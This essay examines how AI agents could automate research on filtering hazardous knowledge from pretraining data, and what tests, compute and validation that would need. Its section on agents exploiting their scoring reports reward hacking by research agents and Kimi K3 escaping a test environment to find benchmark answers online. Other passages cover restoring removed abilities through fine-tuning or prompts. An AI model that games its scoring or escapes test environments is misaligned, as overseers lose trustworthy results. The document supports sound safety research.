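People reading the selected documents would catch obvious propaganda but could miss subtler influences. In Zershaaneh Qureshi's 2026 interview with Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, Evans describes an experiment in which a model learned harmless facts about a person, such as a favourite composer. The facts matched Adolf Hitler, and the model began to identify as him after training. The training data would have passed even a very thorough safety audit. A developer would therefore also need to train a model on the agent's selection and test the model's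 behaviour, using tests the agent did not help write.

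## Which failures of a filter would an automated search not notice?

A curation loop usually tests a model by asking it questions without giving it documents or training it further. But someone who wants to misuse the finished model can paste in papers, let it search the web, or retrain it if its weights are public. A more capable model may also work out things it never read. An agent that searches for filters can cause further failures by fitting the test too closely or exploiting the scoring software. In all these cases the filter still scores well, so the agent has no reason to reject it.

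### What Moonshot measured in Kimi K3.1 Pro

A filter's headline figure can be uninformative, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI announced in October 2026. The released model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a build trained without the filtering.

Moonshot AI made the cuts late in training, during midtraining and reinforcement learning according to Maier. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* confirms that the model is a post-trained version of K3. K3 already solved 33.3% of the tasks, and some of that ability probably came from pretraining, which the cuts didn't touch. The comparison therefore can't show what filtering throughout pretraining would have achieved.

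*Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (Antipov, 2026) describes the test, which uses real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, with up to three attempts at each task and no strict time limit. Antipov notes that a score of 81% doesn't mean the model could break into eight out of ten randomly chosen programs.

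The test also appears to be very small. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds a score of 85.7% for a rival model from DeepSeek. All four published scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21:

7/21 = 33.3%, 17/21 = 81.0%, 18/21 = 85.7%, 19/21 = 90.5%.

If each score is the share of tasks solved, a test with fewer than 200 tasks could produce all four scores only if the number of tasks was a multiple of 21. With 21 tasks, the two builds' scores differ by two tasks. If the builds were equally capable and their results differed on only two tasks, by luck, the unfiltered build would be the one to solve both of those tasks a quarter of the time. With 42 tasks, the gap would be four tasks and the chance one in 16. Antipov attributes the gap to the data removal, which is plausible, but a gap this small is weak evidence for it.

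The model's remaining ability is easier to establish. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had the released model attack simulated company networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026, on these networks. K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack on one network in three of ten tries and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed the hardest network. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, puts the cost at about $42 per successful run. AISI had to disable Mythos 5's safeguards for the comparison, whereas K3.1 Pro ran as released and refused nothing.

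AISI's comparison didn't include the unfiltered model, so its results don't measure the effect of filtering. But they show that a filter can lower a score and still leave a very capable tool for attackers. An agent that only compared filtered models with unfiltered ones would miss this, so the developer also needs to set an absolute limit on the filtered model's remaining ability before the search begins.

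Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing open weights that were better at hacking than any existing model, which is a more modest aim than making the model harmless. Its model matched a closed model from four months earlier, which is consistent with that aim. The company also argues that open models help defenders inspect old software that rarely gets a security review.

### Working out what the filter removed

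The K3.1 Pro results also suggest that a model can regain much of an ability without reading about it directly. If the test has 21 tasks, the unfiltered build solved 12 more than K3, and the filtered build solved ten more. Antipov reports that Moonshot's explanation is that general improvements in programming, finding bugs and carrying out long tasks also make a model better at hacking. Some of the gain may instead come from security material that the cuts missed.

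This is probably a more immediate problem for hacking than for biology. A model can run an attack on a test machine, see why it failed and try again, but it can't check a guess about a virus without a laboratory. Even so, a reader of the *Deep Ignorance* announcement asked whether a model could answer a question that describes what a weapon does without naming it. Li, Tang and colleagues built an artificial world of drugs and filtered out every statement that named a forbidden drug for a given harm, but a model could sometimes still name one.

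A developer could use a harmless subject to test whether a model can reconstruct filtered knowledge. They would filter an advanced branch of science out of the training data, then give the trained model problems that a good reasoner could solve from neighbouring subjects. The model would need time to reason and several attempts at each problem. The developer would also test an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, to measure how many of the problems can be solved with the full knowledge.

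This test doesn't work properly on a small proxy model. The model would fail most of the problems because it reasons badly, regardless of what the filter had removed, so the filter would appear to work. The developer would also have to repeat the test with each more capable model, since a filter that works for one generation could fail for the next.

### Information supplied in the prompt

Filtering keeps a model from memorising hazardous papers, but the model can still use them if they are provided later. EleutherAI tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of papers on hazardous biology. Claude was instructed to write questions that an expert could answer from memory but a non-expert could answer only with the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt.

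Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models fail even when they were given the abstract containing the answer. But none of the defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

EleutherAI's 2025 paper argued that this matters little when a search tool can find the material, because a person could read it without the model's help. That argument was more persuasive when models mainly answered questions. An agent that can gather many papers, compare them and plan the next step gives its user more than the papers alone do.

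A filtered model's ability to use supplied information can be an advantage if the model is closed. EleutherAI suggests that a developer could connect the model to a database of dual-use knowledge only for trusted users. Vetted virologists and the public could then use the same weights, which would avoid the cost of training two models.

A curation loop that tests models only on questions without the source text would never detect that a filtered model can still answer when given the text. Adding questions with the text would not help an agent choose between filters, since most filters would probably get similar results. A developer can still use these questions to check whether the model needs another safeguard. The test requires a proxy model large enough to find an answer in a passage, since a smaller one would look safe only because it lacked that skill.

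### O'Brien's reassessment

Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering and pretraining work for *Deep Ignorance*, now worries that the study presented filtering too favourably. In autumn 2026 O'Brien wrote that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, because attackers can fine-tune them on the missing material or put it in the prompt. O'Brien thinks the paper should have focused on how filtered models can fail rather than on what filtering can do.

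O'Brien also regrets playing down the risk from fine-tuning. At the time, models gave little extra help to someone who already had search tools or the relevant data. But by late 2026, although O'Brien could program, AI agents that ran experiments around the clock were a great help. A capable model might similarly help someone who already has the right papers.

O'Brien expects strict filtering to work for a time and then fail as models improve. A robust safeguard would have to prevent an open-weight model from learning the hazardous material after release and from reasoning about it in a prompt, which O'Brien thinks will require new science, not just larger versions of known techniques. O'Brien also considers Moonshot's results weak and complains that the headlines left this out. One reader replied that few developers of open models seem to discuss filtering, let alone treat it as a complete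 solution.

The reassessment changes the emphasis more than the findings. The experiments showing that filtering removes knowledge are still valid. The 2025 abstract already stated that filtered models could use information in a prompt and that developers needed several layers of defence.

The main reply to O'Brien is that filtering makes misuse more expensive. EleutherAI estimates that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars collecting suitable training text. That expense would stop some people, especially those working alone.

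This reply is stronger for closed models, because outsiders can't change the weights directly and a jailbreak can only draw out what the model knows or can look up. With open weights, one group could pay for the retraining and publish the restored model for everyone else to use for free. Filtering would still delay misuse until someone did that. Filtering also complements circuit breaking, which can stop a model from using a paper it is given but fails after a little fine-tuning.

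An agent can fairly easily add a retraining test to its loop, in which it fine-tunes the filtered and unfiltered models on the same hazardous text and compares them as training continues. EleutherAI's filtered models stayed behind the unfiltered ones throughout such a test, but EleutherAI warns that its attacks give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, so the test may overstate a filter's robustness. Roland and colleagues found that brief fine-tuning restored less of the lost performance in larger models, so tests on small proxies may instead understate a filter's robustness at larger scales.

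### Fitting the benchmark

A filter and its test can miss the same content if they come from the same source. EleutherAI built its blocklist from the WMDP papers and measured success mainly with WMDP questions. It used the existing benchmark as the target and did not try to decide the limits of acceptable knowledge.

WMDP-Bio covers six topics, including dual-use virology, viral vectors and the history and methods of bioterrorism. Documents on a hazardous subject outside these topics could pass through the filter without affecting the score. Repeated optimisation would probably make this worse, because an agent revising its filter to lower the WMDP score would concentrate on the subjects in the test and have no reason to look for others.

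Benchmark scores can also change for reasons unrelated to knowledge. In one attack, EleutherAI adjusted the models' internal activity until they answered 32 practice questions correctly. The adjustment was surprisingly effective on other multiple-choice questions but not on the cloze version. EleutherAI suspects that the models had learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests. An agent that used only one of the two formats could not have spotted the difference.

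The best check is a second set of questions, hidden from the agent, that different experts write from different papers. A language model could write them much more cheaply, but if the same model had also labelled the training documents, it might leave the same subjects out of both. On a small proxy model, where exam scores are no better than chance, an agent can measure the loss on hazardous papers from a new source. If the loss rises on WMDP papers but hardly at all on the new ones, the filter has probably overfitted to the benchmark. Neither check covers practical skill, which needs a separate test on a much more capable model.

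### Agents that exploit their scoring

Reward hacking is a common problem in automated research. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studies agents that can read and change the program that scores them. The hacks it describes are often programs with several steps. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly et al., 2026) cites earlier reports of agents that tried to game machine-learning benchmarks, and of agents that memorised a lookup table during a long-running research task. Constantin reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3 escaped a test environment and looked for a benchmark's answers online.

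Rates of reward hacking can be high. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) measured reward hacking in agents that rewrite parts of a machine-learning program to run faster on a GPU. The rate was 55% for the first agent in a self-improving series, then 39% and 32% for later versions. An agent designed by people had a rate of 39%. The decline is mildly encouraging, because the search selected agents by a numerical grade and could easily have favoured agents that were better at cheating. But 32% is still far too high for a search that nobody checks.

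Even rare cheating can decide the outcome of a long search. The monitor in Anthropic's experiment with automated alignment researchers caught cheating in 2.4% of runs. At that rate, a search of 200 filters would include about five cheats. These would tend to rank near the top, because cheats are meant to raise the score.

Safety filters are especially easy to score wrongly because the agent succeeds when the model does badly on a test. An agent could lower the model's score by removing exam-style documents, which would leave the model unable to handle the question format. The effect could be large, since Rathi and Radford's models improved greatly after practice with the format. The agent might do this without intending to cheat, if it found that removing quizzes lowered the model's score.

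Two controls would catch most of these cases. Every model should get the same short training on harmless multiple-choice questions before the exam, and every trial should include ordinary biology questions in the same format. A filter that lowers scores on the exam and on the ordinary questions equally has probably damaged the model's ability to take tests.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) tests the agent itself. It plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, such as near-copies of test examples in the training data, and compares the agent's public score with its score on hidden data. A large gap shows that the reported improvement was false. For data filtering, a developer could include a control in which the filter's labels are random. This filter should have almost no selective effect on hazardous knowledge, so an agent that repeatedly reports such an effect is exploiting noise or the scoring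 software.

The scoring program should run on a separate machine that the agent can't change. The developer should also rebuild the winning dataset from the submitted filter and train a new model on it, using new seeds and hidden tests. This would expose altered scores, undisclosed steps and much of the luck from picking the best of many trials.

### What the extra tests would cost

The table gives rough costs for models like EleutherAI's, except where it states otherwise.

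| Failure | Extra test | Approximate cost | Can it run on a small proxy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses information in its prompt | 1,000 questions, with and without the source text | Less than a minute of H100 time | Only if the proxy can find answers in a passage |
| Someone retrains the model | Fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazardous text | 34 H200-hours per attack | Yes, using loss, but it may exaggerate recovery |
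| The model reconstructs the knowledge | Problems that require long reasoning from permitted science | A few H100-hours, plus at least 31,000 to train a filtered model and its twin | No |
| The filter fits the benchmark | Hidden questions from new experts and papers | Minutes of H100 time, but possibly over $100,000 for the questions | Yes, using loss on new papers |
| The agent exploits its scoring | Rebuild the winning dataset and retrain | 0.7 H100-hours for four 125-million-parameter models | Yes |

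The first estimate assumes that each question takes about 1,000 tokens across both versions. Answering then takes about two operations per parameter for each token:

2 × (6.86 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 1.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations,

or about 25 seconds at the speed of EleutherAI's training runs. The retraining figure comes from EleutherAI's 17-hour attack on two GPUs. It repeated the attack four times, for a total of 136 GPU-hours, which is less than 1% of the time needed to train the model. The cost of the questions is a guess based on what WMDP cost to make.

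The reconstruction estimate is probably far too low. A 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 550 billion tokens reasons poorly by current standards, so a convincing test would need a much larger pair of models. A developer already training a filtered target model would not have to pay extra for the filtered one, but it would discover any failure only after paying to train it.

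## Do proxy experiments let automated researchers iterate fast enough to matter?

Proxy experiments could let agents improve filters several times faster than people do, provided that the proxies are informative. The main limit is validation, which means training a model on the filtered data that is large enough to show the filter's real effect. If validation takes up a share *v* of a project's calendar time and an agent does everything else *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

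1 / (*v* + (1 − *v*)/*s*).

This is Amdahl's law, which gives the overall speedup of a program when only part of it runs faster. If *v* is 40%, an agent that did all the other work instantly would make the project only 2.5 times faster (1/0.4). Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, applies similar reasoning to programming. If half of a researcher's time goes to other work that can't be sped up, faster coding can at most double output.

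The table applies the formula to a hypothetical 15-week project that has nine weeks of building and testing filters and two three-week validations.

| Change | Other work | Validation | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 weeks | 6 weeks | 1 |
| An agent does the other work ten times faster | 0.9 weeks | 6 weeks | 2.2 |
| The same, and better proxies make one validation unnecessary | 0.9 weeks | 3 weeks | 3.8 |
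| The same agent, with both validations at once | 0.9 weeks | 3 weeks | 3.8 |
| The same agent, with enough GPUs to validate in one week | 0.9 weeks | 2 weeks | 5.2 |

Training one of EleutherAI's 6.9-billion-parameter models would take about three weeks on 31 H100s. At the original pace, researchers would complete about seven such validations a year. An agent could complete at most about 17 in sequence, however fast it works, because each training run would still take three weeks.

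### Making each validation count

Proxies can also improve the filters that reach validation. Suppose each revision changes a filter's quality by a random amount, is equally likely to help or hurt, and is kept only if validation shows an improvement. The next table compares the average improvement per round with the average from validating one revision the agent hadn't tested with a proxy. It assumes quality and proxy scores follow bell curves and validation has no noise.

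| What the agent validates | Full-size runs per round | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|
| One untested revision | 1 | 1 |
| Four untested revisions at once | 4 | 2.6 |
| Sixteen untested revisions at once | 16 | 4.4 |
| The best of 100, by a proxy with a correlation of 0.4 | 1 | 2.7 |
| The best of 100, by a proxy with a correlation of 0.8 | 1 | 5.0 |

An agent with a good proxy could therefore learn more from one full-size run than an agent without a proxy could from 16. Testing 100 filters on 150-million-parameter models would take about 900 H100-hours, or 6% of the compute for one of EleutherAI's runs. This is the best argument for automating the research, since agents can already run such experiments around the clock.

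The argument depends on how well a filter's results on small models correlate with its real effect on large ones. If every small model guesses on an exam, the scores have zero correlation with that effect, so screening 100 filters with the exam would be no better than picking one at random. Nobody appears to have published this correlation for safety filters. A study of how filtering scales would measure it, but EleutherAI and Geodesic Research have lacked the compute for one. O'Brien hoped they could begin in 2026, though perhaps not until the second half.

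Running validations in parallel doesn't require a good proxy, but the compute needed rises much faster than the benefit. Validating one filter in each of 17 rounds takes 18 runs and about 280,000 H100-hours, including one run of an unfiltered model for comparison. Validating four per round takes 69 runs and about 1.1 million H100-hours. Testing four filters at once also prevents researchers from using the results of one to design the next.

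### Adding experiments to a run that is happening anyway

Researchers can save compute by putting several experiments into one training run. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) did this with models of 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The experiments drew on earlier work on subjects including poisoned training data, memorisation and fictional facts. Combining experiments works if each one changes so little of the data that it hardly affects the others.

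A developer could test a filter design in a similar way during its next commercial run. It might choose 200 narrow, harmless subjects, such as beekeeping and medieval coins, and filter out a random half of them. Comparing the finished model's knowledge of the two halves would show how well the method removes a subject at full size, without training an unfiltered twin. If scores varied between subjects with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the difference would be

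10 × √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 1.4 points.

With only 20 subjects it would be 4.5 points, so the test could detect only a large effect. The test would add almost nothing to the cost of training, but hazardous biology may be harder to separate from related subjects than beekeeping is, and the agent would get a result only when the developer trained a new base model. Piggybacking therefore helps much more with a shortage of compute than with a shortage of time.

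### Does compute limit automated research?

The same question comes up in the wider debate about whether AI could rapidly accelerate AI research. Much of that debate concerns the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily research labour can replace compute. Suppose that agents multiply labour by ten while the compute for experiments stays the same, and that labour has a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45. These weights come from a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026) uses in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*.

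- If labour and compute are perfect substitutes, output rises about sixfold.
- If σ is 1, as in Greenblatt's formula, output rises by a factor of 10<sup>0.55</sup> ≈ 3.5.
- If σ is 0, output doesn't rise at all, because every experiment needs a fixed amount of both.

The evidence doesn't settle which case is closest to the truth. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) got opposite answers from two models of the same industry. Labour and compute were strong substitutes in the baseline model, but they could barely substitute for each other (σ was about zero) in a model that allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also calls the evidence mixed. It is unclear whether experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow. If they do, better software alone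 probably can't sustain an explosion in AI progress.

Whether proxy experiments on safety filters are fast enough depends on the test. Exams on a filtered subject become informative once a model is capable enough, which took about 1.8 billion parameters for medicine in Rathi and Radford's experiments. That size doesn't depend on the target model, so these experiments use a smaller share of the compute budget as the budget grows. But testing whether a model can work out what the filter removed requires a model that reasons about as well as the target, so the compute needed rises with each generation.

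Labour and compute also substitute for each other more easily in the inner loop than in the outer one. An agent with few GPUs can still improve a classifier by reading its errors and rewriting the labelling instructions, but the outer loop requires a trained model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour, compute for experiments, compute for running AI models and compute for training as separate bottlenecks. Agents mainly relieve the labour bottleneck, and running them requires compute.

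The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes experiments on pretraining data as expensive, error-prone and slow to give results. Agents could reduce the errors and good proxies could reduce the expense, but final validation would still be slow.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on how much AI speeds up research inside a company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR spent 11 weeks on the work, interviewed about 15 employees and tentatively attributed 80%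 of the current acceleration to AI, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

Doubling overall progress requires a much larger increase in research labour, because progress also depends on compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI would have to make researchers four to nine times as productive to double progress at first, and perhaps ten times as productive to sustain that pace as new ideas became harder to find. If this estimate is right, people and agents at Anthropic are already doing far more work between experiments than people could alone.

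Tadepalli argues that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, and that extra compute explains part of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but training compute is separate from compute for experiments.

This matters for groups that have agents but few GPUs. By Greenblatt's formula, a company that multiplies both its labour and its experimental compute by ten progresses ten times as fast, while a nonprofit that multiplies only its labour by ten progresses 3.5 times as fast. The formula describes AI software progress in general, and research that relies on long training runs would probably gain less.

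METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check METR's reasoning. METR also relied heavily on tasks with clear answers. Improving a classifier's score is that kind of task, but deciding whether a filter has made a model safer often isn't.

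### Why capabilities research gets answers sooner

Agents can use much the same curation loop to make models more capable, and they get those results faster. In small training runs of up to 10<sup>19</sup> operations, models trained on a public corpus from 2025 needed about 12 times less compute to reach the same benchmark score as models trained on one from 2019. Better model designs over the same period cut compute by a factor of 3.7. Greenblatt has said that many of the data improvements look like ones automated researchers could find simply by training models on different data and comparing them. The gains may be smaller in large models, but developers can at least see them in small ones.

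Research on safety filtering gets fewer results from the same compute than research on general data quality. With 1,000 H100-hours, a researcher can run about 110 tests of general data quality on 150-million-parameter models, but fewer than four trials with 1.8-billion-parameter models, which are large enough to test on a medical exam. Measuring loss on hazardous papers takes less compute but is less conclusive, and toxicity and misbehaviour can only be tested after post-training.

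Research on quality filters has better tools for extrapolation too. Mohri and colleagues describe an earlier scaling law that predicts the best filtering threshold from the compute budget. The closest equivalent for safety is a finding in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that the compute slowdown falls along a power law as classifier errors increase. That could help an agent decide whether a better classifier is worth the effort. However, the finding comes from models with up to 521 million parameters and is based on loss on medical text.

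Sharing the same tools could therefore widen the gap between capabilities and safety research. Suppose validation takes 10% of the time in a capabilities project and 40% in a safety project, and a new agent does everything else ten times faster. The capabilities project would speed up by a factor of 5.3 and the safety project by a factor of 2.2.

Tools that shorten training, by contrast, help safety research more than capabilities research. If both teams then get software that halves the time each validation takes, the capabilities project becomes another 36% faster and the safety project another 77%. Better proxies for hazardous knowledge would also help safety research most. Safety may also have more easy improvements left, because so few people have worked on it. AutoData's agents, by comparison, found little left to gain in an already well-curated corpus.

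### Who has the compute and the models?

A useful scaling study would compare filtered and unfiltered models at several sizes. At 20 training tokens per parameter, training pairs of models with 1.8, 7 and 30 billion parameters would take about 160,000 H100-hours, as much as ten of EleutherAI's runs. Adding a pair with 70 billion parameters would bring the total to about 970,000. At an assumed $2 per H100-hour, the smaller study would cost about $320,000 and the larger one $1.9 million. A well-funded nonprofit could afford the smaller study, but either one would leave little money to repeat the experiment with a different filter.

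Large developers could do this work much more easily. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate that, in one week, safety work used 6% of its AI research compute and AI-driven research used about 12%, though the two categories may overlap. If a company had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s for research, 6% of them would provide about a million H100-hours a week, enough for the larger scaling study. But that compute also has to cover all the company's other safety research, so filtering research would have to compete with projects that give results sooner.

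Anthropic published the figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, where it also says it plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data. This would let outsiders see how much compute goes to safety, but it wouldn't give them compute to use.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Governments or cloud companies could therefore supply enough compute for independent validations. They would find it harder to supply a leading developer's training data and methods, which a validation needs for its results to apply to that developer's models.

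Outside researchers also depend on companies for the agents. O'Brien reported that safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model had begun to interrupt work on pretraining for safety. Fable could still launch and monitor training runs, but the safeguards flagged ambitious attempts to make the training software more efficient, especially analyzing detailed GPU timing records. When that happened, O'Brien had to use Opus, a less capable model, and didn't yet know how much this mattered.

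Faster training software could matter a good deal because it shortens the part of a safety project that agents can't otherwise speed up. The safeguards presumably exist because the same software would help someone build more capable models. Vetted access for safety researchers would be one solution. O'Brien also sees open-weight models as a possible source of AI labour if access to commercial models becomes scarce.

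### Finishing before the next pretraining run

Faster research matters if it lets developers release models trained on better-filtered data before they train the next generation. A filter has to be ready before pretraining starts, which can be long before the model's release. Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro on an existing base model, so it was already too late to apply a new filter to the pretraining data.

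If a developer starts a new base model every six months, an agent has time for eight three-week validations between models. That is probably enough to improve a filter substantially if the agent uses good proxies to choose what to validate. If AI-driven acceleration cut the gap to three months, the agent would have time for only four. Faster capabilities research can therefore leave less time for safety validation, even as better agents speed up the rest of the work.

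Slowing capabilities research would give filter research more time. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for this in September 2026 so that safety measures could catch up. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose moving compute from capabilities research to customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which would leave time for about 17 more sequential validations.

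Extra compute for safety research can come from customers or from capabilities research. In the economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), only taking it from capabilities research delays new capabilities. For a filter project, compute from either source would allow more parallel runs, but the delay would also leave time for more rounds of experiments. Gan finds that moving compute from customers to safety research early reduces the risk of catastrophe almost as much as the best policy that also cuts capabilities research. That result may be too favourable for work that has to wait for long training runs.

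Developers also have to be willing to use the filter. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, has explained why the company decided against relying on filtering for chemical and biological weapons. Removing only narrowly relevant text had a fairly small effect, and broader filters had mixed results. Wei expected that a filter strong enough to work would remove so much biology and chemistry that the model would be much less useful to scientists. The filter would protect even less if the model could look things up. Anthropic preferred to screen conversations with classifiers, which it can update whenever someone finds a new jailbreak.

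Wei acknowledged that more research could have improved the filters, and an agent could do some of that research. O'Brien replied that it was unclear whether Anthropic had run the experiments in full or extrapolated from simpler ones, and whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects. In O'Brien's experience, adding more general biology documents made up for most of the harmless knowledge lost to filtering. An agent could compare many such replacements on small models, where knowledge of ordinary biology is easier to measure than knowledge of hazardous biology.

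Developers of open-weight models have more to gain from a better filter, because anyone who downloads a model can switch off a classifier that screens conversations. One well-validated filter could serve many companies, although each would still need to check how it performed on its own corpus. The Singapore Consensus gives priority to shared filters for material such as bioweapon protocols, on the grounds that no developer benefits from training on it.
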